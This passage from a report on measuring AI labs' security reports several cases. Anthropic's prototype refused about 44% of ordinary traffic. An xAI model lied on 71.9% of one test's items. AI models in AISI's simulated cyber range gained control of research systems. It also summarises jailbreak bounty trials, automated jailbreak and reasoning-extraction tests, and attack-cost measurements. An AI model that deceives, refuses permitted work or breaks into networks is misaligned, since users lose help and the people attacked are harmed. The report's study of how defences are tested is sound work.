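For the trial with people, Anthropic worked with HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes. It chose 405 people from 800 applicants, and about 183 of those chosen took an active part. They could earn up to $15,000 by getting the guarded model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The goal was a universal jailbreak, a single approach that works on almost every dangerous request in a subject. Sharma and colleagues estimated from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417, which is why Anthropic says "over 3,000".

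Participants submitted 113 reports. An automated grader compared each answer with the same model's answer without safeguards. No report contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of the unsafeguarded answers. By the stricter standard of similar detail, the most successful participant got six of the ten questions answered across all attempts combined.

However, the system that withstood these people was a prototype that refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website, which is too much for a commercial product. Anthropic then built a version that refused far less, and tested it without human attackers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's post about the research, reports that 86% of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the classifiers, and 4.4% succeeded with them. The new classifiers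 raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. The 183 participants never attacked this version, so their hours of testing and the 4.4% figure are evidence about different systems.

Testing can also show how much each safeguard contributes. Sharma and colleagues ran a sample of prompts from the bounty trial against several versions of the defence. About 16% succeeded against a model with no safety training, and about 14% against one trained to refuse. A classifier screening requests cut the rate to 2%, and adding one screening answers cut it to 0.5%. Incident counts can't provide this breakdown, because a company normally introduces its safeguards together and for all customers at once.

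In February 2025 Anthropic put a model protected by classifiers online for a week and invited the public to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent around 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four people did on the sixth and seventh, one of them with what Anthropic accepted as a universal jailbreak. The company pointed out that its grader gave participants instant feedback, which a real criminal would lack, and that it deliberately left the classifiers unchanged during the week. Both points are fair, but if the test had ended after five days, Anthropic would have reported that nobody had succeeded.

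### OpenAI's test of reasoning extraction

OpenAI's reasoning models work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer. The company hides these steps from users, partly because they are valuable training material for anyone who wants to copy the model. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, describes an internal test of whether attackers could recover the hidden steps. The attackers were AI models that adjusted their approach as they went.

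When the attackers tried to recover reasoning from an earlier request, they succeeded on average 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with new safeguards. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) adds that OpenAI used six attacking models, and that success in extracting reasoning from the request in progress fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. Attackers can choose the easier route, so 0.9% is a more useful measure of the current risk than the 0.2% reported in headlines.

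Unlike Anthropic's automated test, this one changed both the model and the safeguards, so the newer model could explain part of the fall. But AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that differences in general capability account for less than 10% of the variation in how well models resist attack. That makes the safeguards the likelier cause. Running the test on GPT-6 Astra with the new safeguards would check this directly, and OKDIARIO reports that OpenAI is already applying some of them to that model. Even that would not fully separate the effect of the model from that of the safeguards, because one of the safeguards is training the model itself to refuse such requests.

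### How much effort it takes to break in

A success rate depends on which attacks are in the test, so AISI instead measures how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. It tested two leading systems released six months apart, posing as an attacker seeking help with biological misuse. Its expert broke the older system in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the newer one required a new jailbreak and took more than 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long.

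AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. Simple, widely available jailbreaks work on some recent models, and a model that takes hours to jailbreak for requests about biological weapons may take little time on other subjects. AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much work a company puts into its safeguards, which supports the idea that security practices make a difference. Because protection varies by subject, a test on biological weapons is weak evidence of how well a model resists requests about fraud.

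If an expert costs $200 an hour (an invented figure), the fortyfold increase in effort that AISI found would raise the price of a break-in from about $33 to $1,400. That might deter a casual attacker, but not a well-funded group.

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, expresses its results in money for this reason. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports what an attacker using FAR.AI's tools would have to spend to find an approach that works on more than three quarters of the dangerous requests in a subject. In July 2026 the cost was about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The testers found no such approach for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and put the cost above $14,000. They call the results "a floor, not a clean bill of health" because they held some attacks back and a skilled attacker would do better.

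All four companies had written safeguards against misuse by December 2025. An evaluator who looked only at their policies would have missed a gap of more than a hundredfold.

### What a 0.2% success rate means

A defence that fails 0.2% of the time sounds close to perfect. Whether it is good enough depends on how many times people attack it and on whether they need one success or many. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is one minus the chance that they all fail:

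chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − 0.002)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 1 − 0.135 ≈ 86%

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success at 0.2% | Average successes at 0.2% | Average successes at 54% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.002 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 18% | 0.2 | 54 |
| 1,000 | 86% | 2 | 540 |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 20 | 5,400 |

Suppose a filter against weapons requests failed at this rate and a single answer were enough to cause a catastrophe. Over 1,000 attempts, the filter would probably fail at least once, and stopping about 998 of them would make little difference. Keeping the chance of any success below 5% over 1,000 attempts would require a failure rate of about 0.005%, or one in 20,000.

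A distiller, by contrast, needs a great many examples to train a student model. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the student's capabilities depend partly on how many outputs its makers obtain. Collecting 100,000 pieces of hidden reasoning would take about 185,000 requests at a 54% success rate, and 50 million at 0.2%. Fifty million is about three times as many exchanges as Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax together. That many requests would be expensive and hard to hide, and leaks at the 0.2% rate would be a minor loss to OpenAI.

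The risk of catastrophe is lower than the 86% figure suggests. Building a weapon usually takes many steps, and Sharma and colleagues argue that a non-expert needs reliable answers to nearly all of them. Based on their best participant's results, they assume a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. If a process had ten steps and each needed a detailed answer, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%. They offer this kind of model only as an illustration, since real steps are not equally hard and someone who fails can ask again. The provider may also notice an attacker long before the thousandth attempt. The 16,000 requests in the July campaign against OpenAI came to about four per user, which suggests that a persistent attacker may need many accounts.

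The calculation is less reliable if attempts are not independent. A 0.2% average could mean that every attempt has the same small chance of success, or that one approach in 500 works every time and the others never do. In the second case, whoever finds the working approach can reuse it until the provider blocks it, so a distiller could still get the volume it needs. The low rate is reassuring about distillation only if successes are scattered, so testers should report how often a successful attack works again.

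A test in which no attack succeeds leaves a similar doubt. When none of *n* independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, a rough 95% limit known as the rule of three. FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks on each model, according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). For the two models that resisted every attack, the limit is 3 ÷ 1,500, or 0.2% again. This limit applies only to attacks like the ones FAR.AI chose.

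### Who chose the attacks

Insurers' data come from attacks that criminals chose, but in a test, someone on the defenders' side usually chooses the attacks. That choice can affect the result more than the defence does.

The success rate measured before a defence is added can depend on how the test attacks were chosen. Against an Anthropic model with refusal training and no classifiers, about 14% of the prompts sampled from the bounty trial succeeded, compared with 86% of the machine-generated prompts. The model versions and marking rules also differed, so the comparison is rough, but much of the gap probably comes from how Anthropic assembled the prompts. For the automated test, it discarded any prompt that failed against a model with no safeguards, which raises the success rate before classifiers are added. Many prompts in the bounty sample got little even from a model with no safeguards.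 A company that wanted a dramatic "before" figure could get one by filtering its attacks, without obviously cheating.

FAR.AI's results show the effect of attackers' skill. FAR.AI ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided attacks against each model. The random attacks produced 63 of the 448 universal jailbreaks found on Grok 4.5 and 18 of the 249 found on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert-guided attacks produced the great majority with half as many tries.

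AI attackers may now get past defences that stop human ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to look for weaknesses in its other models, succeeded in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. OpenAI measured this itself, and the tests involved attempts to hijack a model, which is a different task from extracting weapons information. Still, the result makes the failure of 183 people in Anthropic's trial less reassuring than it was in early 2025.

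Outside testers reduce the temptation to choose easy attacks. Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, credit AISI, its US counterpart and FAR.AI with attacking versions of the successor system. Rishi Sunak, who set up AISI as prime minister, told the New York Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework", in a report carried by The Indian Express as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. OpenAI's 0.2% is still a self-assessment, because OpenAI built the defence, chose the attackers and announced the result.

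### Attackers improve and old results expire

The 10,000 prompts in Anthropic's automated test were fixed in advance, but real attackers change their methods when they fail. The bounty trial was more realistic because participants could learn from a refusal and try again. OpenAI's test also used adaptive attackers. Even a good adaptive test only measures a defence against the attackers of the time. In February 2026 AISI announced on its blog an automated way of producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Its earlier figure of 7 hours was for a human expert and may overstate the time a well-equipped attacker now needs.

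AISI's most striking example concerns break-ins to computer networks, which are closer to weight theft than jailbreaks are. It built a simulated company that does sensitive commercial research, protected the network with the help of security specialists, and told AI models to gain control of the research systems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An evaluator who had used only GPT-5.6 Sol would have declared the network secure, and that result would have been out of date within months even if the defences had stayed the same.

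The test was easier than an attack on a well-run lab, so it does not prove that a thief could now steal a lab's weights for $168. AISI had switched off the models' own safeguards and some of the network's protections, and nobody was watching for intruders. A configuration error also gave the attackers a better starting position than AISI intended. However, AISI notes that a larger budget or a human guiding the model could have improved the results, so the test may understate what some attackers could do.

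### Whether the tested system is the one on sale

A success rate applies only to the model, safeguards and configuration that were tested, and labs change all three often. Anthropic's prototype was an extreme case, because its very high refusal rate made it both hard to break and unusable.

Installation mistakes can undo a good defence. During the bounty trial, one report seemed to show a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to an error that let up to 128 more tokens (fragments of words) reach the user after the classifier had flagged an answer, and they did not count it as a failure of the classifiers. That is right for judging the classifiers, but an estimate of expected loss should include the error because an attacker would still have received the answers.

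Outside testers may also be unable to check whether a weakness they reported has been fixed. AISI took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for cyberattack requests on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but The Decoder reports that AISI could not verify the final version because of a configuration problem in the system it had received. Finding the jailbreak probably made the product safer, since it gave OpenAI something specific to fix. But AISI had only shown that the old safeguards failed, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's word that the ones customers went on to use were better.

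Customers can also reach the same model by more than one route. After the July extraction campaign, Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI still had to give models hosted by its partners the same protections as its own products. A 0.2% success rate on OpenAI's own service would not apply to a partner's service that lacked those protections, and a distiller needs only one route that works. Measurements on live traffic can catch some of these gaps. Anthropic has published some of these measurements for distillation, which a later section examines.

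## The case for checking whether labs keep their promises

An attack test measures how well a defence works where a lab has installed it, but not whether the lab uses it on every product or has installed it at all. Governance researchers and auditors would check this first, because a practice that nobody carried out cannot have reduced theft or misuse.

Evaluators can check now whether labs keep their promises. For example, they can look up or inspect whether a lab has a programme to detect insider threats. By contrast, recording enough incidents to study may take years, and attack tests can go out of date within months. Checking promises also helps evaluators interpret incident counts. If thefts fell just as much at labs that ignored a code as at labs that followed it, something other than the code probably caused the fall.

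The reasoning works in only one direction, though, since thieves can still rob a lab that keeps every promise.

### Scoring the White House promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assesses whether the 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments kept them. The eight promises are too vague to mark as kept or broken, so the researchers used the commitments' wording to split them into 30 indicators. The promise to protect model weights became three indicators: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, runs a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to the staff who need it.

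The researchers gave each company a 1 or a 0 on each indicator, for a total of 480 scores. A company got a 1 if it had published enough to show that it met the indicator, and a 0 if the researchers found no relevant document or found one that did not prove the point. They used only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024 and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so each company had some control over its own score.

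Two of the four researchers separately scored all 480 items and agreed on 363 (75.6%). All four then discussed and settled the disagreements. Companies earned slightly more than half the points, so two people scoring at random in that proportion would have agreed about half the time. The actual rate was only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues attribute many of the disagreements to the ambiguous wording of the promises.

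The companies scored a little over 50% on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off date. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 42.5%. The gap was even larger between members of the Frontier Model Forum and other companies. The six members had the six highest scores and averaged 74.4%, while the other ten companies averaged 39.0%.

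The July signers' two extra months probably explain little of the gap between their scores and those of the September signers, because both groups had at least 15 months before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises suited the July group's business better from the start. If so, the scores depend more on which companies signed early than on any effect of signing. The researchers have no scores from before July 2023, so they cannot say whether signing led any company to do more. They recommend that companies publish a report about six months after making a commitment, partly to clear this up.

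### Two averages for weight security

Of the eight promises, the one to protect model weights had the lowest average score. Wang and colleagues' published abstract gives 17%, with 11 of the 16 companies at zero, but another version of the paper gives 22.9%. The difference is in how Palantir was scored. To the researchers' knowledge, the software firm does not develop frontier models, so it has no frontier weights to protect. The appendix gives Palantir all three points by default, while the 17% average counts it as zero.

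| Company | Cybersecurity practices for weights | Insider threat programme | Access limited to staff who need it | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Microsoft | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Amazon | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Google | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Palantir | 1 by default, or 0 | 1 by default, or 0 | 1 by default, or 0 | 3 or 0 |
| The other ten | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

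With 16 companies and three indicators, there are 48 points to win:

without Palantir's points: 8 ÷ 48 = 16.7%

with Palantir's points: 11 ÷ 48 = 22.9%

The count of 11 companies at zero includes Palantir, so it fits only the lower average. Leaving Palantir out seems fairer than either method, since a company with nothing to protect has neither kept nor broken the promise. That gives 8 ÷ 45, or 17.8%, so 17% is close.

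Default points distort another average much more. The promise to watermark AI-generated audio and images had the highest average of the eight, 92.2%, largely because companies that generate neither received full marks. The seven companies that generate audio or images averaged 83.9%.

### Does a zero mean no security?

A zero means that the company has not published the evidence, and some zeros probably don't reflect what companies do internally. Google received no point for cybersecurity practices because it had published nothing about how it secures the weights of its Gemini models during training, but it is unlikely to leave them unprotected. IBM sells related security services to its clients but scored zero on all three indicators because it had not clearly said that it used these practices for its own models.

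A lab might also have good reasons to keep quiet about its security. A detailed account of its defences would help a thief to plan, and only one of the eight promises, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A critic could argue that the 17% reflects how little labs disclose, and that disclosing little may itself be good security practice.

Wang and colleagues concede that complete openness could undermine the security the promise was meant to bring. But they argue that because at least one company met each of the three indicators, the others could probably say more without putting their weights at risk. OpenAI, for example, has described an internal service that manages access to sensitive resources, including weights. Anthropic has said it is introducing two-party controls, under which nobody can act alone. A foreign intelligence service would already have assumed most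 of what these statements reveal.

This is a good answer to companies that say nothing. It is weaker evidence of what those companies do, because a lab with excellent defences may disclose little if its lawyers are cautious. No company met all three indicators, and one company's disclosure does not prove that every other company could safely disclose the same fact. If the published statements are true, the scores show the minimum that companies do to protect their weights, and some probably do far more.

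A bounty works only if outsiders know about it, so secrecy is a poor excuse for the low scores on that promise. The average was 34.4%, and eight companies scored zero. Those zeros are better evidence of a broken promise than the zeros on model weight security. Salesforce claimed credit for a bounty programme, but the researchers gave it no point because it had not specified that the programme covered its AI systems.

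These checks depend on companies continuing to publish, and they may be publishing less. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI companies on how much they disclose about their main models. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The 2025 edition used new indicators and added companies, which may explain part of the fall.

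### What the indexes and trackers can see

Wang and colleagues' evidence ends in December 2024. Other groups have more recent evidence, but they look at different things.

The most recent index is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded nine companies from A to F in six areas, using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Meta received a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Unlike Wang and colleagues, the institute also sent companies a questionnaire, which can reveal facts the companies had not published. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it.

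Readers can learn little about theft from the overall grade. It combines 37 indicators, including whistleblowing rules, military use and a company's position on regulation. Several concern misuse, such as tests for dangerous capabilities and bounties for reporting weaknesses, but none has weight security in its title. The experts choose how much each indicator counts, the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, and this edition has two new indicators, so a reader can't tell how much of OpenAI's slip from a C+ to a C reflects a change at OpenAI. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs in use.

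One rough check is to compare the grades with FAR.AI's attack tests, described in the previous section. Among the four companies that FAR.AI tested, both put Anthropic and OpenAI in the top two places, Google third and xAI last. A random ranking would match this order about one time in twelve, so the agreement is encouraging but could be luck. The grades are also a poor guide to the size of the differences. Google scored 2.01 on the index and OpenAI 2.28, although the cost of an attack differed more than fortyfold between their models.

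METR's comparison of safety policies is the narrowest of these sources and the easiest to verify, because it quotes the companies' own documents. Cohere, Meta and Nvidia are among the 11 companies whose policies contained measures to secure weights in December 2025, although all three scored zero on weight security in Wang and colleagues' study a year earlier. They may have improved since, but it is also easier to write a plan than to show that anyone is following it. In many of the plans, the company promises stronger security only once its models reach a certain level of capability, so it can follow its policy fully without having added any protection yet.

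The Midas Project, a watchdog group, compares what companies do with what their policies require. Its tracker, Watchtower, records changes to safety policies and apparent violations of them. Gallagher describes several cases in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. In August 2025 xAI adopted a rule against releasing any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a particular test. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the rule did not apply to coding models. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classed as "High" in cybersecurity capability. According to Gallagher, that classification should have triggered safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself. OpenAI replied that its policy was ambiguously worded and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work on their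 own for long periods.

Cases like these are stronger evidence than a policy document, because they show what a company did when a rule became inconvenient. But a tracker of violations does not count the promises companies kept, so nobody can use it to work out how often labs break their word. The tracker also relies on events outsiders can observe, such as a model release and its test scores. If a lab promised to limit access to its weights and then gave 500 more employees access, the Midas Project would probably never know.

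Scoring labs repeatedly can at least show when they weaken or drop a promise. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their models came close to agreed danger levels. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented the institute's report as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it. An evaluator who compared incidents before and after 2024 and assumed those pledges stayed in force would be studying a practice that labs had partly abandoned.

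### Adopting a measure for show

Management researchers distinguish substantive adoption, in which an organisation changes how it works, from symbolic adoption, in which it mainly changes what it can tell outsiders. Suppose two labs buy the same software to flag suspicious downloads. One has a security team that investigates every alert the same day, while the other sends the alerts to an inbox that nobody has ever opened. Both labs can truthfully say that they monitor for insider threats, and a scorer who relies on public documents would give them the same credit.

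Adoption for show also misleads people who count incidents. In an invented example, ten labs with equal numbers of incidents sign a code, but only four carry out its main measure. Where a lab does so, incidents fall by half, and elsewhere nothing changes:

measured effect = share of labs that carry out the measure × effect where they do

measured effect = 0.4 × 50% = 20%

An evaluator who knows only which labs signed would find a fall of 20% and might conclude that the measure is weak. If she also knew that four of the ten had carried it out, she could divide 20% by 0.4 to get the true figure of 50%. The division assumes that the six other labs gained nothing by signing, but an employee who believes that someone reads the alerts may be deterred even if nobody does. It also assumes that the four labs would not have improved more than the others without the measure.

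The xAI case resembles adoption for show, since the company had a numerical limit that did not stop a release. The institute's reviewers took a similar view of xAI's whole policy, finding no procedure linking a breached threshold to a release decision. But some gaps between words and conduct are not deliberate. For example, a lab may intend to limit access to its weights and then find that hundreds of engineers need them to do their jobs.

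To tell the two kinds of adoption apart, someone has to look at how a measure affects daily work. A real limit on access produces records of refused requests and withdrawn permissions. Monitoring software raises false alarms that staff spend time on. If a large lab has run an insider threat programme for a year without recording any alerts, the most likely explanation is that nobody is monitoring for threats. This evidence isn't public, but an auditor with access to the company's records can check it.

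### What an external audit could add

The external auditors that six companies promised in the White House accord of September 2026 could avoid much of the secrecy problem by inspecting confidential records and publishing only their conclusions. The public would learn a good deal from a statement that a lab's access limits worked as described throughout the year, and publishing it would reveal almost nothing useful to a thief.

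An auditor can also state how confident they are in the conclusion. Suppose a lab granted staff access to its weights 5,000 times in a year (an invented figure), and the auditor checks 60 of these grants at random. If all 60 were proper, the auditor can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the grants were improper. That is far better evidence than a policy document, but it could still leave nearly 250 improper grants. One person with improper access is enough to steal a model, so a careful auditor would also examine the riskiest grants individually.

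Repeated audits would also help evaluators who compare incidents before and after a lab adopts a security measure. Audits would show roughly when the lab started carrying out the measure and when it stopped, which evaluators can't learn from a signed commitment or a published policy.

The accord's controls concern the models' behaviour, however, so its audits would produce some evidence about misuse and hardly any about the theft of weights. Ordinary security audits do not provide that evidence either. Cohere cites SOC 2, a widely used audit of how companies protect their customers' data, but Wang and colleagues gave Cohere no point for this because it included no specific information about model weights.

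An audit is also only as demanding as the standard behind it. Gallagher's example is a document that Anthropic published shortly before a Californian law took effect that requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. She says the document defines levels of risk but attaches no binding measures to them, so an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed it. She contrasts this with financial auditing in the United States, where an independent board, overseen by a federal regulator, writes the accounting rules. AI labs have no equivalent, and an auditor under the accord may have to test each lab against rules that the lab wrote for itself.

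As of November 2026, none of the six companies appears to have published an audit under the accord. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the US government's new Super Intelligence Force met for the first time in October. It commissioned a report on the risks of AI in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, and gave an official, Emil Michael, the job of setting up incident reporting, but neither of these first steps is an audit.

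OpenAI has brought in what the newsletter writer Zvi, in *AI #195*, calls "somewhat embedded evaluators". Evaluators who work inside a company can watch its measures in use instead of reading about them afterwards. How much the public learns depends on what the evaluators can see and whether the company lets them publish their findings.

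## The case that codes do little without penalties

Even if an auditor can discover broken promises, sceptics of voluntary codes expect a lab that faces no penalty to keep the promises that suit it and neglect the ones that cost money. They would assume that a code has no effect of its own unless there were good evidence that it had reduced thefts or misuse.

The argument comes mostly from economists and management researchers who study codes that an industry writes for itself. Their best evidence concerns the American chemical industry, which has published pollution figures for each plant since 1987.

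### Why the wrong companies might join

Companies in the same industry often share a reputation. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), cite industry polls in which most of the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another. When gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the whole chemical industry's reputation suffered. Companies would also have shared any improvement in that reputation, so one that spent nothing on safety could benefit from what the others spent, which economists call free-riding. Nash notes in a chapter on the environmental codes of trade associations that companies can enjoy many of an association's benefits without joining it.

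Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, discusses two further problems. Adverse selection means that the companies with the most to hide gain the most from joining. Moral hazard means that members can put the code on their websites and skip the work if nobody checks. This adoption for show misleads scorers who rely on public documents.

King and Lenox add that a code can act as a "smoke screen". Without a code, each company would respond to public pressure in its own way, and outsiders could use the differences to tell careful companies from careless ones. The accord that six AI companies signed in September 2026 has this weakness. The Future of Life Institute had given five of the six widely different grades that summer, but all five can now tell customers that they signed the same accord.

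### Responsible Care and pollution

The industry's trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created a code named Responsible Care in October 1989 and required all its members to adopt it. The code contained over 100 management practices but set no targets for results. For example, it asked members for an "ongoing reduction of wastes", which King and Lenox point out a company could achieve by using less office paper. Members assessed their own progress each year in a report signed by the chief executive. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members who persistently ignored the code, but had never done so by the time of the study.

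Some members ignored even the easy parts of the code, such as the requirement to make their safety and environmental policies public. In 1992, a campaign group telephoned 192 plants owned by members and asked nine questions about these policies (Li, Khanna and Vidovic 2014, *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*). Only 58% responded, and 17% of those, or about 19 plants, answered every question.

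King and Lenox tested whether the code reduced pollution. They used reports that plants must file with the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They counted 246 chemicals and weighted each by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted for 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. Large plants and some products naturally cause more pollution, so the researchers compared each plant with what they would expect from its size and product:

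relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions expected for that size and product

By this measure, companies that were members when the code began were dirtier than non-members, which is consistent with adverse selection. Members then improved more slowly than non-members. The whole industry cut its toxic emissions by nearly half over the decade and improved faster after 1990, but members improved no faster than they had before the code. An evaluator who looked only at members would have found a large fall in pollution and might have credited Responsible Care with it.

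The finding that members did worse is less certain. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. This test uses only companies that joined or left during the period, and few did, so it could easily have missed a real effect in either direction. King and Lenox concluded that the code had probably not helped, but did not insist that it had done harm.

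Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution*, studied the same question using 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Their main concern was that companies choose whether to join. The code would look worse than it is if dirty companies joined because they needed help, and better than it is if companies that were about to clean up anyway joined for the publicity.

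To get round this, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked for an instrumental variable, an outside push that leads a company to join the code without directly changing pollution at the plant being studied. An earlier version of their study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution*, gives the example of Dow Chemical coming under pressure from local regulators to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining the code then costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway. If Dow joins, its Louisiana plant becomes a member's plant too, though nothing has happened in Louisiana to make it cleaner.

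With this method, members' plants emitted 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants of non-members. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference equals nearly four years of that decline. The earlier version, which covered fewer plants, found no reduction on average. Only some of its tests found an increase, of 7–9% in air pollution per employee, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

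The method fails if pressure in New Jersey affects plants in Louisiana. If Dow's New Jersey engineers shared what they learned with the Louisiana plants, the code would look more effective than it was. But if Dow paid for the New Jersey work out of its Louisiana clean-up budget, the researchers would blame the code for the extra pollution. They also lacked figures for what each plant produced and used the number of employees instead, so a plant that raised output without hiring would seem to have become dirtier.

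### The same code and accidents

The best evidence in favour of Responsible Care comes from the same two researchers. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), Finger and Gamper-Rabindran studied 2,963 plants over the same years and found that the code reduced members' accidents by 69.3%, or 2.99 per 100 plants a year.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran counted accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital, which employers had to report to the federal safety regulator. Their slides on the study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents*, show that members did worse in the raw figures, with 1.59 accidents per 100 plants a year against 1.12 for non-members. The favourable result appears only after they adjust for the kind of company that joins, again with an instrumental variable. The variable relies on federal rules that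 already forced some companies to cut certain air pollutants, which made joining the code cost those companies less. The researchers argue that equipment for capturing fumes does little to prevent falls or explosions.

There are good reasons to doubt the 69%. The sample has only 304 accidents, and the result is significant only at the 10% level. Averaged over all plants, the estimate is 1.8 fewer accidents per 100 plants a year with a standard error of 1.1, so a 95% interval runs from about 4 fewer accidents to a slight increase. The model's predictions are also inconsistent. It predicts that without the code members would have had 4.3 accidents of all types per 100 plants but 6.7 of the types the code was most likely to prevent, which is impossible because the second figure covers only some of the same accidents.

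A simpler method, which matches members' plants with similar plants of non-members, gives an estimate of 0.66 fewer accidents per 100 plants. Given members' actual rate of 1.59, that would be a fall of about 29%. This estimate is more believable, although matching can't account for unrecorded differences. Li and colleagues also found no significant benefit from membership between 1995 and 2010. The code may have helped only in its early years, or non-members may have caught up.

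If the code did prevent accidents but not pollution, the likely reason is that companies bore more of the losses from accidents. An explosion destroys the company's own plant, brings lawsuits and raises its insurance premiums. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that a company can also prevent accidents fairly cheaply, by having managers focus more on safety, and that workers cooperate because they are the ones who get hurt. Cutting pollution often requires expensive equipment, and many of the chemicals were unregulated, so a company that cut them might earn nothing in return.

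AI companies face a similar split. A lab that loses its weights or has its model distilled loses something it paid for, so it already has reasons to take the steps in a code against theft. Misuse is closer to pollution. When a fraudster uses a chatbot to rob pensioners, the pensioners bear the loss, and the lab may lose customers if it makes its filters stricter. Sceptics would therefore expect unenforced promises about misuse to fail first, and would question whether a code against theft added anything. But a lab still has less reason to prevent theft than the public does, since a stolen model could help someone build a weapon and the lab would bear only part of the harm.

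### What outside certification changed

The chemical industry tried outside inspection, which sceptics might expect to fix such a code. When Lenox presented further research on the programme in 2002, the industry replied that it had replaced the old codes and introduced a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005, every member also had to have an independent body certify its management of the whole programme every three years.

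Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members with non-members before and after this change, using 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and also found no significant effect. Serious accidents are so rare that the second study could have missed a modest improvement.

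One plausible explanation is that the certifiers checked management practices while the code still set no limit on emissions, so a company with excellent procedures and high emissions could pass. Li and colleagues also report that by 2002 the association recognised that federal regulation had caught up with the code's requirements, which would leave certification little to add. The audits promised in the September accord, like these certificates, will check a company's own controls, and the chemical industry's experience is a reason not to assume that they will reduce harm.

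### When companies keep promises anyway

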